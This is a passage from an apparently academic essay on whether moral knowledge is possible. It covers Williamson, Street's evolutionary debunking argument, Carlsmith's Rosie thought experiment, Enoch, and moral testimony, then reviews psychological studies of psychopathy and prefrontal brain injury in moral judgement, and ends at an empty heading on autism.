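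"Reason" has to cover more than instrumental rationality. Parfit's man who is indifferent to pains on Tuesdays plans well, and he might also be a first-rate mathematician. If so, being good at mathematics does not guarantee seeing what matters. A realist could say that the man has the power of reason but something stops him from using it on this subject, as Clarke thought corruption could. But then a strong reasoner must also be free of such obstacles to see what matters, and it is hard to say what counts as an obstacle without relying on moral judgement.

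### Williamson on recognising wrong acts

Timothy Williamson (2022), in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*, starts from particular judgements. Suppose someone learns from reliable news reports that an assassin has poisoned a man called Alex, and judges that this was wrong. Many philosophers think she must have inferred it in roughly this way:

1. Poisoning Alex had certain non-moral features, D.
2. Whatever has features D is wrong.
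3. So poisoning Alex was wrong.

Williamson doubts that people reason like this. They are usually more confident of the conclusion than of the second premise, which is likely to have exceptions. For example, poisoning Hitler in 1939 would not have been wrong.

He also asks how she could know the second premise. The basic way is to suppose that some act has features D and judge, on that supposition, whether it is wrong. But this already requires the ability to judge that an act is wrong, which the inference was meant to explain. If she derives the premise from a more basic principle, the same question arises about that principle. If she generalises from other cases, she must first have judged those cases. So not every judgement that an act is wrong can rest on an inference of this kind.

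Williamson thinks people make moral judgements using what he calls a recognitional capacity. People recognise giraffes, furniture and rudeness without conscious step-by-step reasoning, and nobody credits them with a special faculty for each. He says the same of the judgement that a poisoning was premeditated. With practice, an expert chess player can see that Black is winning, and a morally competent person can see that a kicking was wrong. McGrath's view that we can know by looking that an act is wrong fits this account. Once people can recognise wrong acts, they can form principles, test them, and use them to correct their own biases.

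An intuitionist need not accept the whole argument. Audi thinks that someone can know a general principle by understanding it, without going through instances. But Ross, who also thought that the principles are self-evident, believed, as Williamson does, that we recognise particular duties first.

The comparison with chess raises the harder question of how the training works. A player who misjudges positions loses games, and someone who wrongly thinks that a murder was premeditated may learn the truth from the killer's diary. But someone who misjudges whether an act was wrong usually finds out only if another person tells her, or if the judgement conflicts with her other judgements. She can learn to match the judgements of the people around her, but if they share a mistake, she will learn it too.

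Williamson discusses the worry that you may not know slavery is wrong, because you would probably have thought it acceptable if you had grown up in a society that took it for granted. He answers that if you had grown up among people who were sure the earth is flat, you would have agreed with them, yet you do know that it is round. On his view, you know something only if you could not easily have been wrong about it or about similar matters, a condition he calls safety. Growing up in a very different society is too remote a possibility to threaten safety.

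This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the mere possibility of a different upbringing rules out moral knowledge. A sceptic can still point out that we know how the shape of the earth influenced what astronomers believe. Ships disappeared over the horizon hull first, and the earth cast a round shadow on the moon. Debunkers deny that realists can give a similar explanation of how wrongness influences our moral beliefs.

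### Street's dilemma

Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, gives the best-known evolutionary debunking argument. She applies it to all claims about what is good or what anyone has reason to do, and moral claims are among them. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has greatly influenced the content of our evaluative judgements.
2. According to realists, some evaluative truths are independent of all our evaluative attitudes.
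3. So realists must say either that selection had no relation to these truths or that it had some relation to them.
4. If there was no relation, most of our evaluative judgements are probably false, because it would be an extraordinary coincidence if selection had pushed us towards the truth.
5. If there was a relation, it must be that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp the truths. But this is a poor scientific explanation of our judgements, because a better one does not mention evaluative truth at all.
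6. So realism leads either to scepticism or to bad science.

To support the first premise, Street points to judgements that people make in almost every culture, such as that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that having received help is a reason to give it in return. People could have thought that having received help is a reason to harm the helper, but creatures that thought so would have left few descendants. Street claims that selection acted on simple tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's readiness to help another that has groomed it, not that anyone inherits moral opinions. These tendencies influenced the judgements that humans later learned to put into words. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, our considered views about infanticide would probably be different.

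The fifth premise depends on comparing two explanations. According to the first, which Street calls the tracking account, grasping evaluative truths helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Noticing a fire helps people avoid being burned, but an independent truth about what parents ought to do cannot injure those who fail to notice it. On Street's own explanation, parents who thought they should look after their children did so and therefore left more descendants, whether or not they were right. She can also explain why humans tend to care less about outsiders. The tracking account has trouble explaining this tendency, since many people now think it is a moral mistake.

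Naturalists can say that if moral facts are natural facts, perhaps about what helps people to flourish, our ancestors could have had good evolutionary reasons to notice them. Street replies that a naturalist must still know *which* natural facts are the moral ones. Sturgeon and Brink would find out by starting from the moral judgements we already have and making them fit with everything else we know, but selection influenced those judgements too. Selection therefore still casts doubt on how naturalists link natural facts to moral ones, and prediction could not establish that link either.

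### Reflection and the helium robot

People reflect on what natural selection inclined them to think, and reflection has changed a great many moral opinions. Street compares a realist who ignores that selection does not track moral truth to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. Perhaps reflection can guide people toward moral truth, as a compass would guide the sailor to Bermuda.

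She answers that we can assess evaluative judgements only by relying on other evaluative judgements. If most of our starting judgements were false, then in reflecting we have been testing false judgements against other false ones. This will make them fit together better, but we have no reason to expect it to make them true.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates the problem with a robot called Rosie, who lives in a simulation and whose goal is to promote whatever someone has written in a sealed envelope outside it. Her maker, who has never opened the envelope, chose her intuitions about it by asking Angela Merkel what reminded her of apple pie. Merkel oddly associated apple pie with helium, so it seems to Rosie that helium is what is written in the envelope. Even a lifetime of removing inconsistencies from her views will only give her a better organised theory of how to promote helium.

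Bayes' rule explains the mistake. Suppose Rosie knows that the envelope names one of the 118 chemical elements and at first thinks each equally likely, so she gives helium a probability of 1 in 118. She would have had the same intuitions whichever element the envelope named, so they are not evidence for helium over any other element. She should still think the probability is 1 in 118, however obvious helium seems to her.

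In Carlsmith's next version of the story, a witch throws a dart at the periodic table, puts the name of the element it hits in the envelope, and makes Merkel associate the same element with apple pie. Now Rosie would have intuitions about helium only if the element written in the envelope was helium. If she knows all this, she can be certain that it is helium. The envelope still hasn't affected her, but her intuitions and the message have a common cause.

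Carlsmith thinks non-naturalist realists put all of us in Rosie's original position, because they usually hold that moral facts have no effects and that nothing in the natural world determines the most basic ones. Realists therefore need to explain either how we could learn more by reasoning than Rosie can or why our starting points were better than hers.

### Reason as a by-product of selection

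Moral insight may have grown out of other useful abilities, as the ability to do astrophysics did. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think that reasoning helped our ancestors survive and that it also lets us grasp necessary truths, including moral truths that are of no use for survival. They are willing to give up many common-sense convictions as products of evolution, but they think the principle of impartial concern is not such a product, because selection would not be expected to favour creatures who cared as much about strangers' children as about their own.

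Sidgwick had answered Darwin in a similar way. Darwin suggested that if we lived like bees, mothers would think they ought to kill their fertile daughters. According to Crisp, Sidgwick replied that this might cast doubt on common-sense rules but not on the abstract principle of utilitarianism. An intelligent bee could presumably discover that principle too and begin to doubt what her hive had taught her.

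Street had rejected the idea that an ability to grasp independent evaluative truths could be a by-product of selection for something else. She argued that the ability would have to be sophisticated and highly specialised, and that such abilities do not arise by accident. Nobody thinks the human eye is a by-product of this kind. If the ability instead grew out of a simpler ability to grasp evaluative truths, realists must explain how the simpler one evolved.

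This objection seems to assume that moral insight is specialised, which de Lazari-Radek and Singer deny. If moral insight is just reason applied to another subject, it no more needs a separate origin than the ability to do astrophysics does. Everyone agrees that reasoning can reveal conflicts between a person's principles. The real disagreement is about whether it can also show which principle is true. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think it can, but an evolutionary account of intelligence does not establish that.

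Crisp doubts that evolution favours de Lazari-Radek and Singer's principle over its rivals as clearly as they think. We would expect natural selection to produce creatures who care about both themselves and their relatives, so it explains pure egoism no better than pure impartiality. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also cite thinkers from Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism as evidence that people converge on universal benevolence. Crisp answers that these traditions mostly tie benevolence to social roles and to returning favours, which is very different from the utilitarian principle.

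He does think a weaker principle is very hard to deny. Suppose someone must choose between two acts that involve the same injustice, and the only important difference is that one produces more happiness. Crisp thinks every reasonable person would agree that there is a reason to choose that one. This is plausible, and it would be moral knowledge. But it leaves open how much happiness matters compared with justice or promises, so a mind that knew only this would not know what the doctor should say to her patient.

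Guy Kahane raises a further problem in *Evolution and impartiality* (2014). Natural selection gave us both our partiality to our own children and our conviction that suffering is bad. If an evolutionary origin discredits the partiality, it should also discredit the conviction, which would leave utilitarians with very little to weigh impartially. If the conviction can be defended, partiality may have a similar defence.

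De Lazari-Radek and Singer could say that we know suffering is bad from how it feels. In reply to realists who appeal to pain, Street proposes that a sensation is a pain only if the creature that has it unreflectively takes it as a reason to make it stop. The badness of pain would then depend on an evaluative attitude. After certain drugs or operations, some patients report that they still feel the same sensation but that it no longer bothers them, and on Street's definition they are no longer in pain.

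Realists can accept Street's description of pain without giving up realism about it. They already allow that cruelty is wrong partly because of the victim's state of mind, and the victim's dislike of the pain is part of that state. They deny that the badness of the pain depends on anyone judging it bad. However, Street's description doesn't explain how a mind that had never felt pain could work out by reasoning that pain is bad.

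### Enoch's third factor

Other realists concede more to Street. David Enoch, in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010), accepts that realists must explain how we have access to the truths they believe in. He thinks they need to explain why our evaluative beliefs match the evaluative truths as well as they do. His realism rules out that our beliefs determine the truths, and he does not think that the truths cause our beliefs, so he looks for a third factor that explains both. He proposes that survival, or whatever else evolution "aims" at, is at least somewhat good. Selection pushed our ancestors towards valuing things connected with survival. If survival is good, this pushed them in roughly the right direction, and reflection has been able to improve on those early values.

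In Enoch's reply, people start with some values that are roughly true, so they don't have to reason their way to moral truths from nothing. They then need ordinary reflective skills, such as noticing inconsistencies and imagining other people's situations. Other realists make a similar reply but appeal to pleasure, or to what societies need, rather than to survival as Enoch does.

The obvious objection is that Enoch has only replaced a coincidence between our values and the truth with one between what selection favoured and what is good. Rosie could similarly say that whatever reminds Merkel of apple pie happens to match the envelope. Enoch admits that his view still involves something of a miracle, but he thinks this counts against it only slightly. One coincidence is certainly easier to accept than thousands of separate ones. But Rosie would also need only one, and it would be unreasonable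 for her to rely on it.

It is also unclear how far reflection could get from such a start. Male lions that kill other males' cubs leave more descendants. If survival and reproduction are somewhat good, lions have a partly true starting point too, but it is difficult to see how an intelligent lion would learn not to kill cubs just by making his values more consistent. Humans began with more sympathy and a habit of returning favours, which is a better start. Enoch's account therefore seems to need survival to be good and our ancestors' values to have been close enough to the truth for reflection to correct the rest.

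If de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right, Rosie could discover that everyone's good matters equally by reasoning well enough, and her intuitions about helium would be another prejudice to overcome. Any other strong reasoner could do the same, whatever its history. If Enoch is right, Rosie's reasoning could correct her values only if some of them were already near the truth, and none are. On his view, greater intelligence would only make her better at promoting helium, and moral knowledge would be open to humans and perhaps to other minds that began with values roughly like ours.

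### Whether the argument would also undermine mathematics

Realists in both groups also say that the debunking argument would count against mathematical knowledge too. Evolution produced the brains that do mathematics, and numbers do not cause anything, yet people know that 7 + 5 = 12. Crisp, defending egoism, argues that the usefulness of mathematical ability doesn't undermine our belief in elementary arithmetic, so the usefulness of self-concern should not by itself undermine a principle about self-interest.

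A debunker can reply that arithmetic is useful *because* it is true. Suppose seven lions enter a thicket and then five more join them. Someone who thinks this makes eleven will feel safe once eleven have left, and the twelfth may attack him. We have to mention the number of lions to explain why his mistake is dangerous, but we can explain why it helped our ancestors to think they should feed their children by mentioning only that they fed them.

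An evolutionary explanation works for counting small numbers of lions, but mathematicians also know a good deal about infinite sets, and mistakes about those never affected our ancestors' survival. The ability to reason about such sets must be a by-product of something else. So the realists have a point, since people can apparently learn truths that have no effects and were never useful to their ancestors.

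Ethics may not be like mathematics in this respect. Mathematicians can usually settle their disagreements with a proof, whereas Moore and Ross had no such method. We would also expect intelligent aliens to agree with us about prime numbers, but it is much less clear that they would agree about promises. Crisp, who is drawn to the utilitarian principle, now thinks that disagreement with equally capable philosophers should lead him to suspend judgement. The comparison supports the idea of moral truths of reason only to the extent that good reasoners agree on them.

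Some realists extend the comparison to eyesight. Nobody can check their eyesight without relying on their senses, so perhaps it is unfair to demand that moral judgement be checked from outside. Carlsmith grants that we have to start by trusting our senses. But once we do, we can learn in detail how the eye responds to light and why seeing predators benefited our ancestors. When Rosie trusts her intuitions about helium, she learns only that a phone call about apple pie produced them. So even if it is reasonable to trust a source at first, we may later learn something that gives us good reason to stop.

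### Whether ordinary moral knowledge escapes the dilemma

Williamson denies that moral beliefs can match moral truths only by luck, because words get their meanings partly from how people use them. He thinks that if we interpret a group's words correctly, what the group says will count as knowledge, as far as other constraints allow. On this view, if people mostly apply "wrong" to torture and betrayal, their usage helps make it true that the word applies to them.

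This would explain why ordinary speakers know many moral truths without any special faculty. But it brings back the problem of Moral Twin Earth. If another community had evolved to use "wrong" very differently, its use would also help determine what its word applies to, so both communities could be right. To avoid this, Williamson would have to say that the two words have the same meaning despite the difference in use, and then at least one community could be badly wrong. Neither could tell from its own fluent use of the word that it was right.

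Justin Clarke-Doane (2026) raises a related difficulty in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, which discusses a later book by Williamson. He argues that even if people know many mind-independent truths about what they ought to do, this knowledge "does not settle what to do". For example, someone who knew everything that each of the two communities truly calls "wrong" could still wonder which of those acts to avoid.

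Safety may not remove the worry about coincidence either. Suppose the envelope could not have named anything but helium, and the simulation would not run unless Rosie had intuitions about helium. She could not have been wrong, but it still looks like luck that she is right. Werner makes the general point that beliefs can be reliably true because their contents are necessary, even if the believer has no access to the facts.

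Williamson can answer that whether a belief is safe also depends on similar beliefs. If Rosie would form other beliefs in the same way, and they would often be false, then her belief about helium is not safe. This seems right about Rosie, but the same test applies to us. The upbringing and evolved tendencies that lead people to condemn cruelty to their neighbours have often led them to excuse cruelty to outsiders, and the two questions are very similar. Williamson replies to such worries that people may be reliable about what they know well, such as acts in their own society, but unreliable about less familiar cases. That is plausible, and it means that a recogniser could know a great deal about familiar wrongs and very little about unfamiliar ones.

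### Learning right and wrong from others

Most people first learn that lying is wrong because someone tells them. Adults also take each other's word on moral matters. In one of Williamson's examples, a trusted colleague says she saw a job candidate behave obnoxiously but cannot reveal what he did. Many people would believe her. In another, a man explains his problem in full to a friend and asks what he ought to do, because he fears that self-interest will affect his judgement. He already has all the non-moral facts, so he needs only her verdict.

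To gain moral knowledge from testimony, a learner has to understand the speaker's claim. She must grasp "wrong" well enough for her belief to be about wrongness and not just about what annoys her parents. She also has to remember the claim and recognise the situations it covers. These abilities are fairly modest, and a six-year-old has them to some degree. Language models have at least been given a great deal of testimony, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

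It is harder to know whom to trust about morality than about the weather. Anyone can check a forecast by looking out of the window the next day, but checking moral advice usually takes moral judgement. Williamson imagines a woman of wide experience whose advice has generally led to outcomes that nearly everyone later regards as fair. If people tend to judge fairness well in hindsight, her record is good evidence that her advice can be trusted. But in a slave-owning society, nearly everyone who is asked might praise an adviser who helps owners recover runaways.

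A learner with little moral judgement of her own could still look for indirect signs that an adviser is reliable, such as whether he has something to gain, knows the facts, and applies his own principles consistently. A skilled predictor of people would be good at this. She might notice that slave-owners are more likely than anyone else to say that slavery is harmless, and give their testimony less weight. But self-interest can lead either side into moral error, so she needs something else to know that the slave-owners are mistaken and not the slaves. A few sound moral judgements of her own would make her much better at judging whose testimony to trust.

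Many philosophers nevertheless feel that there is something wrong with simply deferring to others on a moral question, but not with asking them for directions. McGrath calls this the puzzle of pure moral deference. If there are moral facts and some people are better at finding them, it is unclear why the rest of us should not just ask those people.

### Hills on knowledge without understanding

Hills's solution to the puzzle is that a person who defers may gain knowledge but still lack moral understanding, which matters most. When Eleanor takes Mary's word about eating meat, she may know that Mary's claim is true, but she doesn't grasp *why* it is true. She also lacks the abilities that Hills ties to moral understanding, such as explaining the claim and judging similar cases.

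Mary can tell Eleanor her conclusion, but she cannot give Eleanor these abilities just by telling her things. According to Hills, this is true even if Mary adds a reason. If Mary says that eating meat is wrong because of the suffering it causes, Eleanor could then know the reason too. But if Eleanor has no idea what that reason implies about eating oysters, or a hen that lived happily in someone's garden, she does not understand it as Mary does.

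A medical student could be in the same position. Suppose a senior doctor tells her not to promise a frightened patient that the operation is entirely safe. She believes him and does the right thing. The next patient says he would rather not hear about the risks, and she does not know whether keeping quiet would be as bad as lying. She also could not justify her conduct to the first patient's family except by saying that she was following the senior doctor's instructions. Hills holds that moral understanding matters because people need it to justify themselves to others and to do right acts for the reasons that make them right.

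Williamson replies that a person facing a hard decision may owe it to everyone affected to take the best advice available, and that refusing to defer would not give her understanding either. He adds that deference has the same limitation on other subjects. Someone who follows financial advice without question, for example, is unlikely to understand why it is good. This is a fair reply to people who find moral deference shameful, but it does not contradict Hills's claim that a person who defers still lacks understanding.

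Paulina Sliwa goes further and argues that understanding why something is so *is* knowing why it is so, a view that Williamson finds convincing. If she is right, the senior doctor can pass on some understanding by explaining that the patient is relying on him for the truth. Hills would say that the student can know this and still not know what to tell the next patient. But such a student seems to know rather little about why the lie would have been wrong. She has learned that it had to do with trust, but not how. She seems to lack some of the knowledge, rather than to have all of it and lack something else. Examples and corrections could supply more of it, and those often come from other people too.

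Hills would still be right that a single piece of testimony gives a learner very little ability to handle new cases. A mind that had only stored many correct verdicts could therefore be helpless in a case that the people it learned from had never discussed.

In *The Object of Moral Understanding*, Samuel Dishaw (2024) argues that Hills's definition leaves out part of moral understanding. In his example, which is much like the doctor's, a journalist called Anna is about to report from a war zone. If her parents learn where she is going, they will lie awake worrying, and she can keep it from them only by lying. After thinking carefully about both considerations, she concludes that she should lie, which Dishaw stipulates is a mistake. She cannot understand why lying is right, because it isn't, or why telling the truth is right, because she doesn't believe it is. Yet she plainly understands a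 good deal about her situation. A person can therefore have some moral understanding without knowing the correct verdict, which is the reverse of Eleanor's case.

Dishaw also imagines a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a vital medicine and raise its price enormously. The manager can explain very well why this would be wrong, but he does not see its wrongness as a reason not to do it. Railton would probably regard him as another Knave, who has the moral knowledge and does not care. Dishaw thinks the manager is also making a cognitive mistake, because he never concludes that he should not raise the price. A second manager who reaches that conclusion but gives in to greed does not make this mistake.

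Dishaw argues that the first manager can understand why raising the price is wrong even if he does not understand what it is for something to be wrong. In another of Dishaw's examples, Alice does not know that ophthalmologists are doctors, but she knows that the job pays well. If Zoe became an ophthalmologist for the pay, Alice can understand why Zoe chose the job, because the fact Alice is missing plays no role in the explanation. Similarly, the manager is mistaken about what follows from an act's being wrong, and what follows is not part of what makes the act wrong.

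If Dishaw is right, a mind could pass all of Hills's tests and still lack an important kind of moral understanding. It is uncertain whether testimony could supply it. People could tell the manager that the wrongness of an act is a reason not to do it, and he could repeat this, explain what they meant, and predict exactly when they would say it again. If he then asked why he should believe them, they could give him more examples of wrong acts, but he would already agree that those acts are wrong.

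## Evidence from psychopathy, brain injury, autism and childhood

Dishaw invented his hedge fund manager, but psychologists have studied real people who seem to know what is wrong without caring about it. They have also studied people with brain injuries, autistic people and young children to find out which abilities someone can lack and still make moral judgements. One person who entirely lacked an ability but still had moral knowledge would show that the ability is not necessary.

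People rarely lack one ability completely while having all the others, so the evidence seldom shows the effect of lacking a single ability. Psychologists also cannot measure moral knowledge as realists understand it, because there is no agreed list of moral truths to mark answers against. Most of their tests show whether a person answers as most people do. Answering that way is good evidence of moral knowledge where most people are right, as they presumably are about hitting children, but not where they may be wrong.

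### Young children and the moral/conventional test

Much of this research uses a test that psychologists first designed for children. In the test, people judge whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it (Levy 2014, *Psychopaths and blame*). Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting someone or pulling their hair is wrong even if the teacher allows it.

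*Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders* (Dolan and Fullam, 2010) used a standard version of the moral/conventional test, with eight stories set in a school. In the four moral stories, a child hits another child, knocks one over, smashes the school piano or takes someone's bag. In the four conventional stories, a boy wears a skirt, two children talk in class, a child walks out without permission, and a child turns his back on the teacher. After each story, the tester asked whether the act was OK, how bad it was from 1 to 10, why it was bad, and whether it would be OK if the teacher said anybody could do it.

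A child who says that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it treats its wrongness as independent of what the teacher thinks. Three-year-olds plan poorly and cannot follow an abstract argument, so this kind of moral judgement seems to need little skill at either. It is less clear that they have discovered anything for themselves, because parents react differently to hitting and to bad manners, and a child could learn the distinction from those reactions.

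Some moral responses may appear even earlier. *Cultivating conscience* describes experiments in which three-month-old babies looked longer at puppets that had helped another puppet than at puppets that had hindered it, and older babies reached for the helpers. However, the ManyBabies project repeated the reaching experiment in laboratories around the world and reported in 2024 that babies chose the helper no more often than chance would predict. Even a reliable preference would show only that babies like helpers, not that they have beliefs about what anyone ought to do.

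Judging people fairly also requires some understanding of their intentions. Jean Piaget thought children up to about six judge by consequences rather than intentions, according to *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment*. Later researchers told children stories about accidents and failed attempts. Margoni and Surian (2016), in *Mental State Understanding and Moral Judgment in Children with Autistic Spectrum Disorder*, conclude from these studies that even preschoolers can take intentions into account.

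Critics doubt that the moral/conventional test separates two kinds of wrong. Authority can matter to plainly moral questions. For example, it is wrong to steal a child's bag, but a teacher may be entitled to confiscate it. In 2007 Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues reported that many adults who would condemn a ship's officer for whipping a sailor today thought the same whipping would have been acceptable three hundred years ago, when it was a normal punishment. They thought the wrongness of a serious harm depended partly on the rules of the time. By the test's standard this is a mistake, but it is not obvious that these adults were less competent moral judges than a three-year-old who passes the test.

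Passing the test also requires very little moral knowledge. A slave-owner's son could have sorted all eight stories correctly and still thought that none of it applied to slaves.

### Psychopathy

The traits of psychopathy include superficial charm, dishonesty, impulsiveness and a lack of empathy and guilt. Researchers usually assess prisoners with the Psychopathy Checklist, which a trained rater fills in, and other people with questionnaires. Psychopaths generally have normal intelligence, so if they could not tell right from wrong, normal intelligence would not be enough for moral knowledge. Their lack of empathy and guilt would be the obvious explanation for the failure.

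James Blair reported in 1995 that psychopaths failed the moral/conventional test. According to Levy, the psychopaths in Blair's small sample tended to say that *no* transgression would be acceptable, whoever permitted it, so they treated talking in class like hitting. They were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare. Blair suggested that humans, like many social animals, have a mechanism that inhibits violence when a victim shows distress. He thought that children need this mechanism to learn why hitting differs from talking in class, and that psychopaths lack it.

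Another possible explanation is that prisoners have good reason to look as strict as possible. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) therefore made 109 prisoners choose whether each act was a moral or a conventional wrong, so that nobody could do well by condemning everything. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did. This removes much of the reason for thinking that psychopaths lack normal moral knowledge, though it does not prove that they have it.

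Dolan and Fullam only partly replicated Blair's results. They tested 115 boys aged 13 to 18 in secure care or young offenders' institutions, of whom 45 had high psychopathy scores, 31 medium and 39 low. Under ordinary rules, the three groups distinguished moral from conventional wrongs equally well, though the high scorers thought both kinds more permissible than the low scorers did. When the teacher permitted the acts, the high scorers distinguished the two kinds less sharply than the medium scorers did.

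*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies that used different tests, with 4,376 participants in total. Some used sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a train that will otherwise kill five people. Others asked people to rank reasons for a decision, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Overall, psychopathy had a correlation of 0.14 with unusual moral judgement (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22), which means it accounted for roughly 2% of the variation in people's answers. The average correlation was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones, which suggests that even 0.14 may be too high.

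The correlation between psychopathy and answers to moral dilemmas was 0.16. The researchers counted a utilitarian answer, such as pushing the man, as a sign of a deficit. De Lazari-Radek and Singer might well score it the other way round, because if utilitarianism is true, people who would push the man are closer to the truth about this case than people who would not, whatever their motives. So the correlation shows at most that psychopaths' answers are slightly unusual.

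The reasons behind psychopathic people's moral verdicts may be more revealing than the verdicts themselves. Across five samples, people with more psychopathic traits gave somewhat less priority to general ethical principles (a correlation of −0.22). In a separate analysis, Marshall and colleagues found that such people also gave less weight to whether an act harms someone (a correlation of −0.26). The researchers regard this as a difference in what people find relevant, not as a moral deficit. A realist who thinks that harm matters a great deal could reasonably call it a mistake, like that of a doctor who foresees that a lie will deceive her patient but gives this hardly any weight. But the correlations are modest, so plenty of people with strong psychopathic traits must care about harm as much as other people do.

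Larsen seems right that the meta-analysis provides little evidence for the popular belief that psychopaths cannot make moral judgements. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) noted that researchers had taken the mixed findings to show a puzzling gap between psychopaths' normal moral knowledge and their immoral behaviour. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, a study of 102 students, found a small-scale version of this gap. Students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to say that they *would* sacrifice someone for the greater good, but no more likely to say that it was acceptable. A later study of offenders, *Rational, emotional, or both?*, found no meaningful association between total psychopathy scores and moral decisions, although separate components of psychopathy were associated with different decisions.

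A psychopath could do well on these tests, however, by knowing what other people think, like the predictor who knows what a panel of doctors would say about a lie but cannot judge the lie herself. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an experiment that tried to separate these two abilities. The researchers asked some American online workers whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others whether society would. If psychopathic people only misread society's standards, psychopathy should be equally related to both sets of answers. The results suggested that they somewhat misread those standards and also have different standards of their own.

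Even where psychopaths do judge differently, a lack of feeling may not be the reason. *Psychopaths Are Impaired in Social Exchange and Precautionary Reasoning* reports a study in which imprisoned psychopaths and similar prisoners who were not psychopaths had to choose what to check to find out whether someone had broken a rule. The psychopaths did worse when the rule concerned cheating or taking precautions against danger. Someone who has trouble noticing cheats and hazards could make some odd moral judgements even if their feelings were normal.

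Psychopaths are a poor test of the theory that emotion reveals value, because they have some feelings and grew up among people who told them what was wrong. They do suggest that someone with much less guilt and empathy than usual can recognise ordinary wrongs.

### Injuries in adulthood and in infancy

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, above the eyes. People with damage to it often become emotionally flat, make bad decisions and behave inappropriately. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) review studies in which such patients had trouble with imagining the future, recognising emotions, empathy and moral judgement, among other things. It is therefore hard to tell whether any one of these problems causes another.

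Patients who suffer this damage as adults usually keep their general intelligence and most of what they knew about right and wrong. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio described a man who scored normally on tests of social knowledge and moral reasoning, even though his life had deteriorated severely after his injury. These patients typically answer ordinary moral questions, such as whether to commit tax fraud, as other people do, according to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*.

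People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex differ from others mainly in their judgments of cases where someone has to cause serious bodily harm with their own hands to save several lives. Michael Koenigs and colleagues reported in 2007 that these patients were more likely than others to approve of causing the harm, as *How does morality work in the brain?* recounts. They also tend to judge by outcomes and overlook intentions, so they might see little wrong in a failed attempt at poisoning. It is easier to call this judgment a mistake than their approval of harming someone to save others, because few moral theories imply that a would-be murderer is innocent if the poison doesn't work.

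Damage to the hippocampus, which people need for memory and for imagining scenes, has the opposite effect on the dilemmas from ventromedial damage. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with hippocampal damage on both sides of the brain approved of sacrificing one person less often than other people did. Their skin responses also showed more emotional arousal during the task, whereas patients with ventromedial damage show less. Both results fit the idea that emotion inclines people against harming someone directly, but they leave open whether the emotion helps people see that the harm is wrong or prevents them from seeing that it is right.

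The effects are very different when the damage comes early in life. Steven Anderson and colleagues described two such patients in 1999. One was a 20-year-old woman who had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months, and the other was a 23-year-old man whose brain tumour had been removed at three months. Both had normal intelligence and had grown up in stable middle-class homes with well-behaved siblings. But they stole, lied and assaulted people, and neither showed any guilt.

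On a standard test of moral reasoning, these two patients approached dilemmas mainly by asking how to avoid punishment, as ten-year-olds typically do. Patients injured as adults, by contrast, can usually state the relevant moral considerations, at least when they have time to think and nothing real is at stake.

*Arrested development* (Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues, 2014), a larger comparison, supports the difference. It found that patients with early ventromedial damage were more likely to endorse actions that served themselves by breaking moral rules or harming others, while patients injured as adults rejected such actions as often as healthy people did. One early-injured patient thought it would be fine to lie on a résumé or harm an annoying boss, according to the University of Iowa (2014). ZME Science reports that the early-injured patients answered normally on non-moral questions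 and when helping the greater number involved little conflict. The earlier the injury, the more likely patients were to endorse selfish acts.

Comparing people whose brain damage began early in life with people injured later separates learning about morality from remembering it. Someone who goes blind at forty still knows that lemons are yellow, but this does not show that she could have learned it in the same way without sight. Similarly, a person who loses normal emotional responses at forty may still know that it is wrong to lie on a résumé, because she learned it when her brain was intact. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* suggests that people injured later may compensate by drawing on experience from before the injury.

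The patients injured early in life heard the same moral testimony as their brothers and sisters. Their parents were attentive, and their teachers and therapists tried to correct them. Normal intelligence therefore does not seem to be enough for a human child to learn from good moral advice, even when there is plenty of it. Anderson and colleagues suggested that the injury might disrupt how a child learns from reward and punishment. If so, a mind that learned in some other way might not need whatever these patients lack.

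Prediction and planning could be the missing ability. Both of Anderson's patients did badly on a planning puzzle. They also lost money in a gambling game because they kept choosing cards that paid well at first but cost more in the long run. A child who cannot anticipate the results of her actions would have trouble learning from them. However, patients injured as adults fail the gambling game in the same way and still keep their moral knowledge, so poor foresight doesn't destroy that knowledge once someone has it. These two cases cannot show whether a child needs foresight to acquire it.

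Damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes gives some reason to think that planning is not the whole explanation. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* notes that childhood injuries to the upper outer part of the region mainly affect abilities such as planning and are less disabling, whereas ventromedial injuries disrupt social development. But this evidence comes from a few case reports, and injuries are rarely confined to one anatomical area.

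Early damage does not always have the same result, either. One registry contained seven people whose prefrontal cortex was injured before they were about five. Five had poor social abilities despite fairly normal intelligence, one had wider cognitive problems as well, and one had no significant impairment. It would be useful to know how that last person learned right from wrong, since a single clear exception could show that this learning does not require an intact prefrontal cortex.

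### Autism

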